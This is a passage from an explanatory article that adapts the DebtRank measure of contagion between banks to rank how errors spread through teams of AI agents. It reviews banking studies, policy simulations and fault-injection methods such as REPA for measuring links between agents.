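The bank with equity of 8 has lent 6 to one borrower, so the weight is 6/8, or 0.75. If the borrower loses half its equity, the bank writes the loan down to 3 and its own equity falls to 5. The bank has lost 0.375 of its equity, which is the weight times the borrower's distress of 0.5. If the borrower then loses half of its remaining equity, the loan falls to 1.5 and the bank loses another 0.1875 of its original equity, which is the weight times the borrower's additional distress of 0.25.

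The lender's new loss depends only on the borrower's new loss, so a node can pass on distress many times without double-counting:

h_j(t+1) = min{1, h_j(t) + Σ_i W_ij [h_i(t) − h_i(t−1)]}

Keeping the 2012 formula but letting nodes stay active would count some distress twice. In the example, the bank would apply its weight first to 0.5 and later to the borrower's total distress of 0.75, so it would record a loss of 7.5 on a loan of 6.

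Visentin and colleagues call the 2012 version "acyclic DebtRank" and the revision "cyclic DebtRank". The names refer to whether distress can keep circulating, and both versions work on networks with or without loops.

With equal value weights, the two versions give these scores for complete failures:

| A failure of … | 2012 version | 2015 revision |
|---|---|---|
| **Searcher** | 0.517 | 0.552 |
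| **Planner** | 0.352 | 0.352 |
| **Coder** | 0.320 | 0.320 |
| **Tester** | 0.202 | 0.225 |
| **Reporter** | 0 | 0 |

Searcher's score rises because Planner now passes on its increase in distress from 0.9 to 1. This raises Coder from 0.72 to 0.8, Tester from 0.36 to 0.4 and Reporter from 0.504 to 0.56. A complete failure of Planner causes the same levels, so Searcher's score is now Planner's score plus Planner's own value weight. Planner and Coder keep their old scores because the extra distress could only reach an agent that has already failed.

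When most of the value is on Reporter, the revision also changes the ranking. Searcher rises from 0.507 to 0.558 and overtakes Planner, which stays at 0.508. The near-tie in the 2012 version resulted from the rule that stopped Planner from passing on the rest of its distress.

### Why the 2012 version gives a lower bound

Bardoscia, Battiston and colleagues prove that the 2012 algorithm never gives larger losses than their revision. One reason is that the 2012 algorithm lets fewer nodes pass on distress at each step. The other is that it caps each weight, the ratio of loan to equity, at 1, while the revision uses the full ratio and caps only the resulting distress. Suppose a bank with equity of 8 has lent 10 to a borrower that loses half its equity. The bank loses 5, or 0.625 of its equity, but the 2012 algorithm gives only 0.5 because it caps the weight at 1.

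Something similar could happen with AI agents. If Coder's work is already worthless when 80% of Planner's instructions are wrong, a test in which Planner fails completely would give a weight of 1, which understates the harm from smaller errors.

The gap between the two versions can be larger for partial failures, because fewer agents reach the cap. If Searcher starts at a distress level of 0.5, the 2012 version gives 0.277 and the revision gives 0.365. The revised figure is half of the 0.73 that the damped formula gives Searcher with β at 1, because the two methods are the same calculation as long as no node reaches 1. Counting repeated circuits, which Battiston and colleagues objected to in 2012, is legitimate for small failures, and the formula overcounts only when a node has already reached 1.

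The two versions agree on the harm to a node if there is only one path to it from the node that failed. That is true of every pair of agents in the five-agent workflow without loops, but not if a shortcut is added. If Searcher also sends a short summary directly to Coder, with a weight of 0.1, Searcher's 2012 DebtRank falls from 0.497 to 0.368, even though it can now do more harm and the workflow still has no loops.

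This happens because a small error reaches Coder before a much larger one. The summary raises Coder's distress to 0.1 at step 2. At step 3, Coder passes on this amount and becomes inactive, just as Planner's error of 0.72 reaches it. Tester therefore ends up at 0.05 instead of 0.36, and Reporter at 0.07 instead of 0.504. The revised version passes on both errors and gives Searcher 0.541.

Shortcuts like this are likely wherever several agents read the same document, so the revised version is the safer choice for ranking them. But it assumes that errors keep circulating until nothing changes. If a team of agents always stops after two rounds of testing, for example, its operator can stop the calculation at the same point.

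### When small failures grow

The revision also connects DebtRank to the principal eigenvalue, λ. Until some node reaches 1, new distress spreads by the same linear rule as any small failure, so it dies out if λ is below 1. The total then settles at

h(∞) = h(1)(I + W + W² + …) = h(1)(I − W)⁻¹

Here h is a row of distress levels and I is the identity matrix. If a node's distress reaches 1 during the calculation, the cap reduces the result.

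If the eigenvalue λ is above 1, at least one bank eventually defaults. Bardoscia, Battiston and colleagues stress that this happens whatever the size of the initial shock, as long as the shock reaches the loops that amplify it. The algorithm then removes the defaulted bank, which has no equity left to lose, from further rounds. If λ for the remaining network is below 1, the distress levels off, so an unstable system doesn't necessarily collapse completely.

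The planner whose third identical worker pushes λ above 1 shows how sharp the change can be. Suppose that one worker makes a small mistake, with a distress level of 0.01:

| | Two workers | Three workers |
|---|---|---|
| Principal eigenvalue | 0.89 | 1.10 |
| Planner's final distress, 2012 version | 0.007 | 0.009 |
| Planner's final distress, 2015 revision | 0.025 | 1 |

With two workers, the mistake grows somewhat and then levels off, but with three it grows until the planner fails completely and every worker reaches a distress level of about 0.8. With three workers, a mistake a hundred times smaller would lead to the same outcome after more rounds. The 2012 version doesn't show the difference between two and three workers because it stops after the first few exchanges.

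The result for three workers depends heavily on the rule being linear. If the agents ignored very small errors, the mistake might die out at once. The non-linear rule allows for this. With α at 2, a distress level of 0.01 has only about a seventh of the effect it has under the linear rule. An eigenvalue above 1 is therefore a reason to test whether small errors actually grow in a team of agents over many rounds.

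### Several failures at once

DebtRank can also measure the harm from a group of nodes that fail together. All the nodes in the group, S, start in distress at step 1, and the algorithm runs as before. The score again leaves out the initial distress:

R_S = Σ_j h_j(T) v_j − Σ_j h_j(1) v_j

Leaving out the initial distress can make a larger group look less dangerous. With equal weights, Searcher's DebtRank is 0.517 in the 2012 version, but the group of Searcher and Tester scores only 0.472. The group scores lower because Tester's distress counts as harm caused by Searcher when Searcher fails alone, but as initial distress when both fail together. *The multi-layer network nature of systemic risk* (2015) also defines a total that includes the initial distress. By that measure, Searcher alone accounts for 0.717 of the system's value and the pair for 0.872. The total is better for comparing groups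 of different sizes.

The complete failure of a large group would obviously bring down the system, so Battiston and colleagues mainly suggest giving every node in the group a small amount of distress instead. They call the result Group DebtRank and use it to model a shock that slightly weakens all banks at the same time.

The 2012 rule is least suited to cases where every node starts in distress, because every node then becomes inactive after one step and the algorithm counts only direct harm. When all five agents start with a distress of 0.1, the rule gives further distress worth 0.07 of the system's value. The revision gives 0.223, more than three times as much, because the distress continues around the loops.

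Neither calculation can show two failures making each other worse. *Catastrophic disruption cascades driven by the nonlinearity of systemic risk* (Fialkowski, Havlin and Thurner, 2026) applies the 2012 version to every pair of banks in a reconstructed network of 19 and reports that the loss from a joint failure never exceeded the sum of the two separate losses. The paper explains that this follows from the method, because the cap and the rule that each bank passes on distress once can only reduce the total.

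In a supply chain, by contrast, a manufacturer with two suppliers of the same part may cope with losing either one but have to stop if it loses both. Fialkowski and colleagues simulated failures in a network of firms in Ecuador, reconstructed from tax data, using a model that allows for such substitution. For one pair of firms, the losses in total production from each firm failing alone added up to 0.36%, but the loss when both failed together was 94%.

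AI agents can have backups too. If Planner had two search agents and could work with either, tests that disabled one at a time would give both a weight near zero. Group DebtRank would therefore put the harm from losing both near zero, even if Planner needed at least one of them to work.

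## How well have these measures worked for banks?

DebtRank produces plausible rankings of banks, and in simulations, acting on its scores prevents most large chains of failures. Researchers still know little about whether the scores match the damage that real bank failures cause. The main obstacle is that loans between banks are usually confidential, so researchers have often had to fill the impact matrix with substitute data or estimates.

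### The largest borrowers from the Federal Reserve

Battiston and colleagues introduced DebtRank in a 2012 study of the financial crisis. They used records of the US Federal Reserve's emergency loans to banks around the world, which reached $1.2 trillion outstanding at once. The Fed kept the details secret until Bloomberg News won their release in court. The records cover 407 institutions over 1,004 days, and from these they selected the 22 that had owed the Fed more than $5 billion on average, including Citigroup, UBS and the Royal Bank of Scotland.

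The records show what each bank owed the Fed but not what the banks owed each other, which is needed to calculate DebtRank, so the researchers used shareholdings instead. If one bank owned shares in another at the end of 2007, they assumed that a failure of the second would harm the first. Each bank's largest shareholding got a weight of 0.2 and smaller ones got proportionally less, so a bank could survive the failure of at least five others. The 0.2 came from Brazil, the only country for which they could find the average ratio of interbank loans to equity.

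They then adjusted the weights for share prices. As a bank's stock market value fell, they raised all the weights pointing at it in proportion, up to the limit of 1. For example, if a bank had lost half its market value, they doubled these weights, which made the bank twice as easy to harm.

The average DebtRank rose from 0.08 at the start of the crisis, when no bank scored above 0.25, to 0.52 at the peak. By then, many banks could each put more than 70% of the network's value in distress, although each held less than 10% of the total assets. The correlation between DebtRank and asset size fell from 0.4 at the start to 0.2 around the peak, according to the supplement by Battiston and colleagues. They conclude that size alone is a poor guide to systemic importance. The low correlation shows that the two rankings differ, but not which one is more accurate.

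Battiston and colleagues also gave all 22 banks a distress level of 0.1 at once, which produced losses of 22% to 65%, depending on the period. Under the 2012 rule, a shock to every bank at once spreads only one step, so these losses reflect how many links each bank had (about 12 in each direction) and how large the weights had become. Battiston and colleagues attribute the amplification to the many paths through the network, but longer paths added nothing to these figures.

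### DebtRank against the other measures

Using the same impact matrices, Battiston and colleagues compared DebtRank with eigenvector centrality, damped impact and a default cascade, in which only banks that fail completely pass on losses. All four ranked the banks in a similar order. They differed in how they responded to the crisis:

| Measure | Response during the crisis |
|---|---|
| DebtRank | Starts to rise well before the peak and is high at the peak |
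| Default cascade | Above zero only in the days around the low in share prices in March 2009 |
| Damped impact | Rises somewhat at the peak, with no build-up before it |
| Eigenvector centrality | Barely responds |

The default cascade responds late because nothing spreads until a loss exceeds some bank's equity. Eigenvector centrality scores are only relative, so they can stay the same while every bank becomes more dangerous. The comparison left out the principal eigenvalue, which would have been a fairer choice of warning signal because it always rises when any weight increases in a strongly connected network like this one.

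The case for DebtRank as an early warning is weaker than the table suggests. The shareholdings stayed fixed at their 2007 values, so falling share prices drove the whole rise from 0.08 to 0.52. DebtRank could not have given an earlier warning than share prices, because it rose only when they fell. Battiston and colleagues acknowledge that all the measures follow market value "by construction" and that the exercise illustrates what one could do with real exposures. The comparison does support the narrower claim that, given the same weights, DebtRank detects a gradual loss of safety that a default cascade misses until late, and that the choice of measure makes little difference to the order of the banks.

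### Reconstructing the missing loans

Banks often publish the total amounts they have lent to and borrowed from other banks. These totals limit which networks are possible, but they don't determine the network. Suppose that banks A and B have each lent 10, banks C and D have each borrowed 10, and A and B each have equity of 8. If A lent everything to C and B lent everything to D, then a collapse of C makes A lose 10 and fail, while B loses nothing. If A and B each split their lending evenly between C and D, they each lose 5 and survive.

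Bardoscia, Battiston and colleagues (2015) dealt with this by generating many possible networks from the lending and borrowing totals of 183 listed European banks from 2008 to 2013. For each year, they drew a random set of links with a "fitness model", which makes links more likely between banks with more interbank business. They then used a standard algorithm to assign an amount to each link so that every bank's lending and borrowing matched its published totals. They repeated this to get 100 networks and averaged the results.

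The researchers reduced the value of every bank's external assets (everything except its loans to other banks in the network) by 0.5%. A bank with external assets of 90 and equity of 8, for example, would lose 0.45, or about 6% of its equity, before any distress spread. Contagion then multiplied the initial losses by about three in normal periods and six during the crisis. The 0.5% shock was enough to bring losses close to their maximum in 2008, but in 2013 it took a shock about five times as large. The 2012 version of DebtRank would have given losses smaller by a factor of 1.3 in 2008 and 1.7 in 2013.

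Bardoscia, Battiston and colleagues shocked one bank at a time and found that the banks that did the most harm to others were also the ones that others harmed most. They call this undesirable because the system would be safer if the most dangerous banks were also the most robust. The network reconstruction may have contributed to the result, since a fitness model tends to give banks with a lot of interbank business many links in both directions. The pattern may not carry over to AI agents. Large banks both borrow and lend, but a workflow can begin with an agent like Searcher, which harms others and is never harmed itself.

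Averaging over 100 networks shows how much the results vary among the networks the method produces, but not whether any of them resembles the real one. Supervisors are better placed because they can now see many individual loans. Aarab, Gottron and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating granular data into a multilayer network*, combined several confidential datasets to map actual exposures between the euro area's largest banking groups in June 2021, when the supervisors' list included 114 such groups.

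Aarab and colleagues built a separate network layer for each kind of connection between banks, such as long-term loans, short-term loans and holdings of each other's securities, and ran DebtRank on these exposures. The layers differed markedly in which banks were central, and the researchers warn that merging them into one network can misidentify the banks that matter most in a particular market. An analyst with real data doesn't have to guess the loans, but still has to decide which connections belong in the same matrix.

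### Publishing the scores

If DebtRank identifies dangerous banks, regulators could use it to change how banks lend. The evidence for this comes from simulations, beginning with *DebtRank-transparency* (Thurner and Poledna, 2013). In its model, 100 banks lend to firms, and a bank that is short of cash borrows from other banks. When firms don't repay their loans, a bank can fail, and its failure can bring down the banks that lent to it.

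Normally, a bank in the model asks potential lenders in random order. In the "transparent" version, it can see every lender's DebtRank and has to ask the one with the lowest score first. The rule screens lenders rather than borrowers because the lender takes the loss if the borrower fails, and a lender with a high DebtRank would pass that loss on to much of the system. Banks with high scores get hardly any chance to lend until they have paid down their own debts.

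In 10,000 simulations of each version, the worst cascades in the normal version destroyed 80% of the banks. In the transparent version, the worst destroyed 40 banks, or about 30 if the model recalculated the scores after every loan. Lending between banks increased. The first failure occurred at about the same time in both versions, after 138 steps on average, because it usually began with a firm that the rule did not affect.

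Thurner and Poledna then replaced DebtRank with a ranking based on Katz centrality, and the results were practically identical. This matches the 2012 comparison, in which the measures ranked banks in a similar order. When a rule uses only how nodes rank, a simpler measure such as Katz centrality may be good enough. DebtRank's added complexity is more useful when the size of the loss matters, as it does for a tax.

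### Taxing loans by the risk they add

A bank that takes out a loan has little reason to care about the damage its failure would do to banks it has never dealt with. Poledna and Thurner (2014), in *Elimination of systemic risk in financial networks*, propose a tax that would make it pay for that damage. They start from the loss that the whole system can expect:

expected systemic loss = V Σ_i p_i R_i

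Here V is the total value of the system, p_i is the probability that bank i defaults, and R_i is its DebtRank. The formula accounts for the likelihood of failure, which DebtRank leaves out. To set the tax on a loan, the central bank would calculate the sum with and without the loan. The tax is proportional to the increase, so a loan that doesn't increase the sum is tax-free.

Suppose the system is worth 1,000, a borrower has a 1% chance of default, and a new loan would raise its DebtRank from 0.30 to 0.32. If nothing else changes, the loan adds 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.02, or 0.2, to the expected loss. The same loan from a different lender might add almost nothing. In data on interbank debts across a whole country, Poledna and Thurner found that debts of the same size differed by a factor of a thousand in how much they added to systemic risk, a difference that a rule based on loan size would miss.

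In a simulation of banks, firms and households, a tax on loans that increase systemic risk led banks to look for untaxed loans. This changed the lending network until large cascades of failures almost disappeared, while the volume of lending stayed the same. Caccioli notes in a later review that a tax based only on the size of each loan reduced the available credit instead.

The formula adds up each bank's expected loss, which ignores the chance that several banks fail together for a common reason. Its authors acknowledge this gap but assume the effect is comparatively small. The formula would also need good data on default probabilities, because an error in p_i changes the tax as much as an error of the same proportion in the DebtRank.

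### Capital surcharges

Regulators chose a different policy. Under the Basel III rules, banks with high importance scores must hold extra capital, from 1% to 3.5% of their assets after adjusting for risk. Poledna, Bochmann and Thurner (2016), in *Basel III capital surcharges for G-SIBs fail to control systemic risk*, added these surcharges to the simulation and compared them with the tax. ("G-SIBs" are global systemically important banks.)

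The surcharges barely reduced the cascades, which still reached up to 20 banks, while the tax almost eliminated them. When Poledna and colleagues doubled and tripled the surcharges, average losses fell, but lending between banks fell by roughly the same factor. Larger surcharges also led to more firms failing together, because banks that had taken losses cut their lending to firms to restore their required capital, and some of those firms then ran out of money.

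The researchers also varied what the importance score was based on. When it depended only on what a bank owed other banks, the surcharges reduced but did not eliminate the largest losses. When it depended only on what other banks owed it, medium-sized losses became more common and the largest ones remained. The more a bank owes other banks, the more its failure can harm them, whereas its loans to other banks determine how much it could lose if they fail. Poledna and colleagues argue that the official score gives too much weight to assets and so mostly measures how much a bank could lose. An operator of AI agents could make a similar mistake by checking the agents that read the most instead of the ones that other agents rely on.

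The result does not settle how well the real rules work. The model has no cross-border business or complex financial products, so Poledna and colleagues had to leave out two of the five categories in the official score. Thurner and Poledna also worked on all three simulation studies and proposed the tax that came out ahead.

The policies based on DebtRank worked in these simulations even though the model did not share DebtRank's assumption about partial distress, since losses spread between the simulated banks only when a bank defaults. This makes the simulations more convincing as tests of DebtRank. However, the simulated central bank knows about every loan between banks, and no bank tries to avoid the rules by doing business elsewhere.

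### Tests against real failures

*Network models of financial systemic risk* describes a test of a different model against actual bank failures. Huang and colleagues took data on 7,846 US commercial banks in 2007 and divided their assets into 13 classes. They cut the value of one class and assumed that any bank that failed would sell everything it owned, lowering prices for the other banks. They compared the banks that failed in the model with those that actually failed between 2008 and 2011. The review reports that the model had predictive power and traced the failures to falling values of commercial real estate loans.

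That model spreads losses through assets that banks have in common and includes no lending between them. The test was also about which banks would fail, whereas DebtRank estimates how much harm each failure would do. The 2012 study of Fed borrowers could not provide the missing evidence, because its 22 banks did not include Lehman Brothers, the best-known failure of the crisis.

A proper test of DebtRank must measure the damage after important banks collapse. Governments try hard to prevent such collapses, and Poledna and Thurner point out that they bailed out hundreds of banks during the crisis. We don't know how much harm those failures would have done. Operators of AI agents can instead make an agent fail on purpose in a test copy of the system and measure the damage.

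### Does distress spread as DebtRank assumes?

A more basic objection is that lending between banks may not spread much damage. In studies that apply default cascade models to real banking systems, the failure of a few banks rarely sets off a domino effect, according to *Network models of financial systemic risk*. Glasserman and a co-author proved that, in a widely used model of how banks settle their debts, contagion adds little to any bank's probability of default. Battiston and colleagues replied that the model gives this result because it shares out the initial losses among the banks but can't amplify them.

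DebtRank finds larger losses because it lets distress spread before any bank defaults. Even if loans do lose value that early, it is unclear how much they should lose. Under the linear rule, when a borrower loses 10% of its equity, its lenders write off 10% of their loans to it. A borrower that still has 90% of its equity will probably repay in full, so the rule looks too harsh for small losses.

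Researchers have mainly responded by replacing the linear rule. In the non-linear version with α at 2, a lender owed 6 by this borrower would write off 0.1 instead of 0.6. Bardoscia and colleagues tried different values of α on a system of European banks and found that α determined how strongly the network amplified distress. Caccioli considers the non-linear version more realistic and notes that, much as in the original, networks divide into those that amplify small shocks and those that don't. Other researchers have gone further and derived the value of each loan from the uncertain value of the borrower's other assets.

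These replies make the method more flexible, but the right value of α is still unknown. Until it is known, figures such as the three- to sixfold amplification in Europe are best read as what would happen if the linear rule held. Rankings are probably less sensitive to α than totals are when banks' scores are far apart, but the five-agent example showed that agents with close scores can change rank.

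### What else spreads losses, and what supervisors do

DebtRank can also underestimate losses because banks affect each other in ways other than lending. If a bank in trouble sells its investments, their prices fall, and every other bank that holds them takes a loss. Caccioli writes that studies of banks suggest this channel does more damage than lending does. Caccioli and colleagues found that the two channels together could make the Austrian banking system unstable even when neither caused large cascades by itself. Poledna and colleagues extended DebtRank to cover both channels for banks in Mexico and found that ignoring the interaction between the channels greatly underestimated the losses.

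Battiston and colleagues built a stress test that starts with a shock to banks' assets, spreads the distress with DebtRank, and then has banks sell assets to bring their borrowing back into proportion with their equity. *Network models of financial systemic risk* reports that the later losses exceeded those from the initial shock, so a test that counts only the initial losses could miss most of the damage.

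Supervisors have started to include contagion effects in their analysis. *Integrating contagion risk into the 2025 EU-wide stress test* (Grassi, Kosiahn and colleagues, 2025), published by the European Central Bank, analyses how losses grow as they pass between banks and other financial firms. It also covers exposures to clearing houses, which stand between the two sides of a trade. This is evidence that contagion now matters in supervisory work, but it doesn't show that supervisors rank banks by DebtRank. The European Central Bank staff who calculated DebtRank from real exposures published their results as their own views.

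## How could the links between AI agents be measured?

An operator of AI agents first has to find out which agents can affect each other, and then test how much a bad output harms the agent that receives it. These steps are needed because there are no loan records or balance sheets from which to calculate an impact matrix.

### What counts as a link

One agent's output can change what another agent does in at least five ways:

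- **Messages:** Software places one agent's text in another's context, which is the text a model reads before it responds. Searcher's findings reach Planner this way.
- **Shared memory and files:** One agent writes a note or edits a file, and another reads it later. Neither has to know that the other exists.
- **Delegated tasks:** Planner tells Coder what to build. If the instructions describe the wrong product, Coder's work can be flawless and still useless.
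- **Tool results:** An agent queries a database or runs a program and acts on the result. If another agent wrote the data, the link starts at that agent. Otherwise, the tool can be a node of its own.
- **Approvals:** One agent signs off on a piece of work, and other agents then rely on it.

A wrong approval does harm only if the work was bad. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which agents were building a file-transfer tool. The reviewer asked for checks on interrupted transfers, but the tester wrote tests for an unrelated square function, and these passed the next review. To measure the weight of an approval, an operator therefore has to insert errors into the work and count how many the reviewer lets through.

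Two agents may share several of these channels, but the impact matrix has only one entry for each direction between them. The simplest approach is to corrupt everything that one agent passes to the other and measure the combined effect. Testing each channel separately takes more runs but shows where a check would help.

### What logs show

*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that wraps around an existing set of agents and records each message's sender, receiver and channel, along with calls to tools and models. *AgentTrace* (Wang, 2026) turns logs into a network with three kinds of link: between consecutive actions by the same agent, between sending and receiving a message, and between producing and using data. This takes 0.12 seconds per run and needs no language model. However,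 Wang tested it on 550 synthetic failures, and the method assumes that the logs are accurate.

If the logs are less tidy, a language model can look for links in the transcript. *ASCon* (2026) prompts the model to link two steps if the later one uses the earlier one's content, works within a goal or constraint the earlier one set, or responds to it.

Shared memory is the hardest case, because an agent can read a note without leaving any record. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* uses a language model and fixed rules to sort runs into four overall patterns, such as a chain or a shared pool of messages. The method identified the pattern correctly in 93.8% of 851 existing runs. In 408 runs from a single framework, where the log format offered no clues to the pattern, accuracy was 76.5% overall and 56.9% for shared pools. Recovering every individual link would presumably be harder, so it is better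 to log each read from the start.

Even a complete log doesn't show the weights of the links. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates an exposure network, which records who could see whose messages, from an influence network, which records whose messages changed someone's beliefs. Only what an agent has seen can influence it, so every influence link is also an exposure link. Many exposure links may have a weight near zero, such as those that carried Gemini's ignored artwork in the AI Village.

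Counting the messages between AI agents doesn't measure how much one agent affects another. A planner that sends one instruction at the start can do more harm than a worker that sends fifty progress reports. In *AgentSoV*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) estimated how much each instruction from an orchestrating agent affected the final output of a multi-agent system. The estimates ranged from below 0.1 to about 1.1, although each was for a single instruction. In *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026), agents of different sizes compete for tasks. When the agents had no shared memory, the largest one contributed most to accuracy in every kind of task, even where the system selected another agent more often.

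### Running the same task twice

An operator can measure a link's weight by running the same task with and without an inserted error and comparing the results. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Messages Go Wrong* with 100 tasks, three arrangements of agents and three models. Their software intercepted a message between sender and receiver, then dropped, delayed or altered it. In the runs without an inserted error, messages passed through the same software unchanged, so the software itself could not explain a difference in results.

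Their measure of harm leaves out tasks that fail anyway:

loss = (tasks that succeed in the clean run but fail with the error) / (tasks that succeed in the clean run)

This gives a weight between two agents if "succeed" and "fail" refer to the receiver's output instead of the final result. Suppose Coder writes correct code for 80 tasks in clean runs, but fails at 64 of those tasks when the operator replaces Planner's instructions with wrong ones. The weight from Planner to Coder is then 64/80, or 0.8. The operator doesn't need to know whether agents have anything like a bank's equity, because the weight already reflects any ability Coder has to absorb errors.

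The test has to keep Coder's other inputs unchanged and stop at Coder's first response. If the run continued, Coder's later work would include harm that had travelled back through Tester and Planner, and DebtRank would count that harm a second time.

A link's weight also depends on how the agents around it are connected. In one set of tasks, Zhou and colleagues dropped the message that carried a worker's evidence to the next agent. Every run failed in two arrangements of the agents. In a third, where a copy of the evidence also went straight to the agent making the decision, 94% to 100% of runs succeeded. The first two arrangements did better when the lost message was a tool result from earlier in the task, with 35% to 76% of runs succeeding. The researchers looked closely at 110 such runs. In 82 of them, the agents later received similar data again, and 74 of those runs succeeded. The other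 28 runs, in which they did not, all failed.

Two problems can make the estimates too low. First, some scheduled errors never take effect. This happened to 318 of the 16,200 errors that Zhou and colleagues scheduled in their main experiment, and an operator who counted such runs as harmless would underestimate the weights. Second, some failures give no immediate warning. About a fifth of the failures with complete records gave none, rising to 76% when a message arrived with some of its content missing. The operator therefore has to check the receiver's work instead of waiting for an error message.

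### Separating harm from noise

Language models can respond differently to the same prompt, so two runs may differ even without an inserted error. In the experiments in *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026), the researchers control for this by asking an agent to reconsider its estimate without showing it anyone else's. An operator can likewise repeat the clean run. If Coder fails at 10% of the 80 tasks the second time, some of the 64 failures were probably noise.

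The problem gets worse as runs get longer. In *Who Broke the System?*, Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out that changing one step often changes later prompts, tool results and coordination. When Seyedghorban and colleagues delayed one message by a second in ChatDev, a system of agents that write software, the run took 59 seconds longer on average, but the median increase was only 6.6 seconds. They interpret this as the delay cascading through the system. Ordinary variation between runs may explain part of it, since the content of the message stayed the same.

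### Which error to insert

An entry in the impact matrix describes the effect of a complete failure, so the inserted error should be severe. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compares weak, medium and strong errors with removing an agent altogether, using four workflows with 50 cases each. Weak errors often left the agent doing most of its job, while removal could make an agent look unimportant because others compensated for the missing input. Since a wrong answer and a missing one are different failures, an operator worried about confident mistakes should insert those instead of removing the agent. Repeating the test with milder errors shows whether harm rises roughly in proportion to the severity of the error, as DebtRank assumes.

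Asking a language model to predict what would happen if an agent were missing is cheaper than actually removing the agent. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents that Matter*, compared such predictions with real removals on a planning benchmark based on Minecraft. The predictions used about a fifth as many tokens (the units of text that models process and providers charge for), but they were wrong in 30% to 52% of cases. Most errors were predictions that the system would succeed when it actually failed. More capable models did not consistently make better predictions.

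### How REPA splits a weight in two

*From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses paired runs to predict how errors spread through an entire workflow. The method is called Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents (REPA).

A separate language model, the observer, compares each agent's input and output in the clean run with those in the run with the error. It gives each change four scores from 0 to 1, one for each kind of error: factual errors, hallucinations, unfaithfulness to the sources and irrelevance to the task. These scores measure how much the content changed, which is not quite the same as harm, because the clean run may already be wrong.

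REPA then estimates two steps for each call to an agent, v:

x_v^in = A_v f_v

x_v^out = M_v x_v^in

Here f_v lists the changes in everything that feeds into the call, including the outputs of earlier agents and any error inserted directly. The matrix A_v describes how these changes combine into a change in the agent's input. M_v describes how the agent turns that into a change in its output, so it represents the agent's susceptibility, which the ValueFlow framework also estimates. M_v is a four-by-four matrix because one kind of error can become another. For example, if its entry from factual error to factual error is 0.5 and its entry from factual error to hallucination is 0.3, a 0.4 change in the input's factual error changes the output's factual error by 0.2 and its hallucination by 0.12.

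Yu and colleagues fit the two matrices separately with a form of regression that penalises large entries and rules out negative ones. Without negative entries, a change in one input can never cancel out a change in another, so the model can't directly represent a correct source that overrides a false one.

The link from agent u to agent v is the product

W_vu = M_v A_v^[u]

where A_v^[u] is the part of A_v that applies to u's output. (The subscripts are in the opposite order from the impact matrix, where the agent doing the harm comes first.) With only one kind of error, this is an ordinary multiplication. A weight of 0.8 from Planner to Coder could mean that all of Planner's error enters Coder's input and Coder filters out a fifth of it. It could also mean that only 80% gets in and Coder filters out nothing. A single paired test of Coder's output can't distinguish the two, but REPA can because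 it measures the input as well.

### Unrolling the rounds

Many agents repeat the same loop. REPA treats each call to an agent as a separate node, in call order. In the five-agent example, Planner's first call leads to Coder's first call, then to Tester's first, and then to Planner's second. With a fixed number of rounds, the loop becomes an acyclic graph, since no call can affect an earlier one.

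Suppose Planner's first call has an error of 0.1. With the example's weights, this leads to an error of 0.08 in Coder's first call and 0.04 in Tester's. Coder's notes and Tester's results each contribute 0.016 to Planner's second call, for a total of 0.032, which leads to about 0.026 in Coder's second call. If the second version of the code is the final one, the extra round has cut the code's error by about two thirds. This assumes Coder starts afresh. If it edits its first draft, the graph also needs a link from Coder's first call to its second.

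To get the total effect, REPA adds up the effects along all paths:

S = I + W + W² + … + W^L

Each power of W covers the paths with that number of links, and L is the length of the longest path. The predicted change in the final output is

ŷ = C S M B z

From right to left, z is the inserted error, B describes how it enters the agents' inputs, M applies the agents' responses, S carries the result along the paths, and C selects the final output.

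The 2015 version of DebtRank follows the same series below the cap, but here the series always ends because the unrolled graph has no loops. The lack of loops also means that the unrolled matrix has a principal eigenvalue of zero, so an operator who wants eigenvector scores has to calculate them from the original network, with one node per agent.

### How well REPA's predictions hold up

Yu and colleagues tested six workflows: a chain of agents, parallel voting, debate, a hierarchy, a feedback loop with a fixed number of rounds, and a mesh. They ran each with three of Alibaba's Qwen models, mainly on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. They fitted the matrices on one set of questions and tested the predictions on another.

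The test measured how well REPA ranked conditions by how strongly an inserted error changed the final output. A rank correlation of 1 means the predicted and measured orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. REPA's rank correlation averaged 0.84 across the three models. Direct regression, which predicts the final change from the inserted error without modelling the agents in between, averaged 0.47.

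REPA did much less well at predicting the size of the change. Its average error was 0.22 to 0.24, compared with 0.25 to 0.26 for direct regression. Yu and colleagues also tested it in ten settings, seven on topics such as DNA and black holes and three with multi-document questions. The rank correlation averaged 0.81 but ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, and the average error ranged from 0.02 to 0.49. On photosynthesis, for example, the rank correlation was good, at 0.82, but the average error was 0.39. REPA's estimates are therefore better suited to ranking than to predicting losses.

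Three details weaken the comparison as evidence for ranking agents. First, REPA did not rank agents by the harm they could do. It ranked conditions, which differ in workflow, kind of error and where the error enters. Second, direct regression used the same formula for a given workflow whether the error went to every agent or just one, so part of REPA's advantage may come from knowing where the error entered. Third, the observer received some information about the inserted errors, which could have biased its scores even though it was told not to treat that information as evidence.

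Yu and colleagues also used REPA to choose where to apply retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and adds relevant passages to a model's input. Giving the passages only to the agent call that REPA selected raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points over no retrieval, with 16% more tokens. This was more accurate than giving them to the first agents in the workflow, and it used fewer tokens. Giving them to every agent used nearly twice as many tokens. Compared with that, REPA's choice was 4 points more accurate with the largest model but less accurate with the other two, by 2 points with the smallest and by more with the third. These results show that adding passages at one well-chosen place can be enough, but not that REPA found the best place, because the comparison did not include a randomly chosen agent.

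### From logs to a ranking

An operator could combine these methods into a procedure with six steps.

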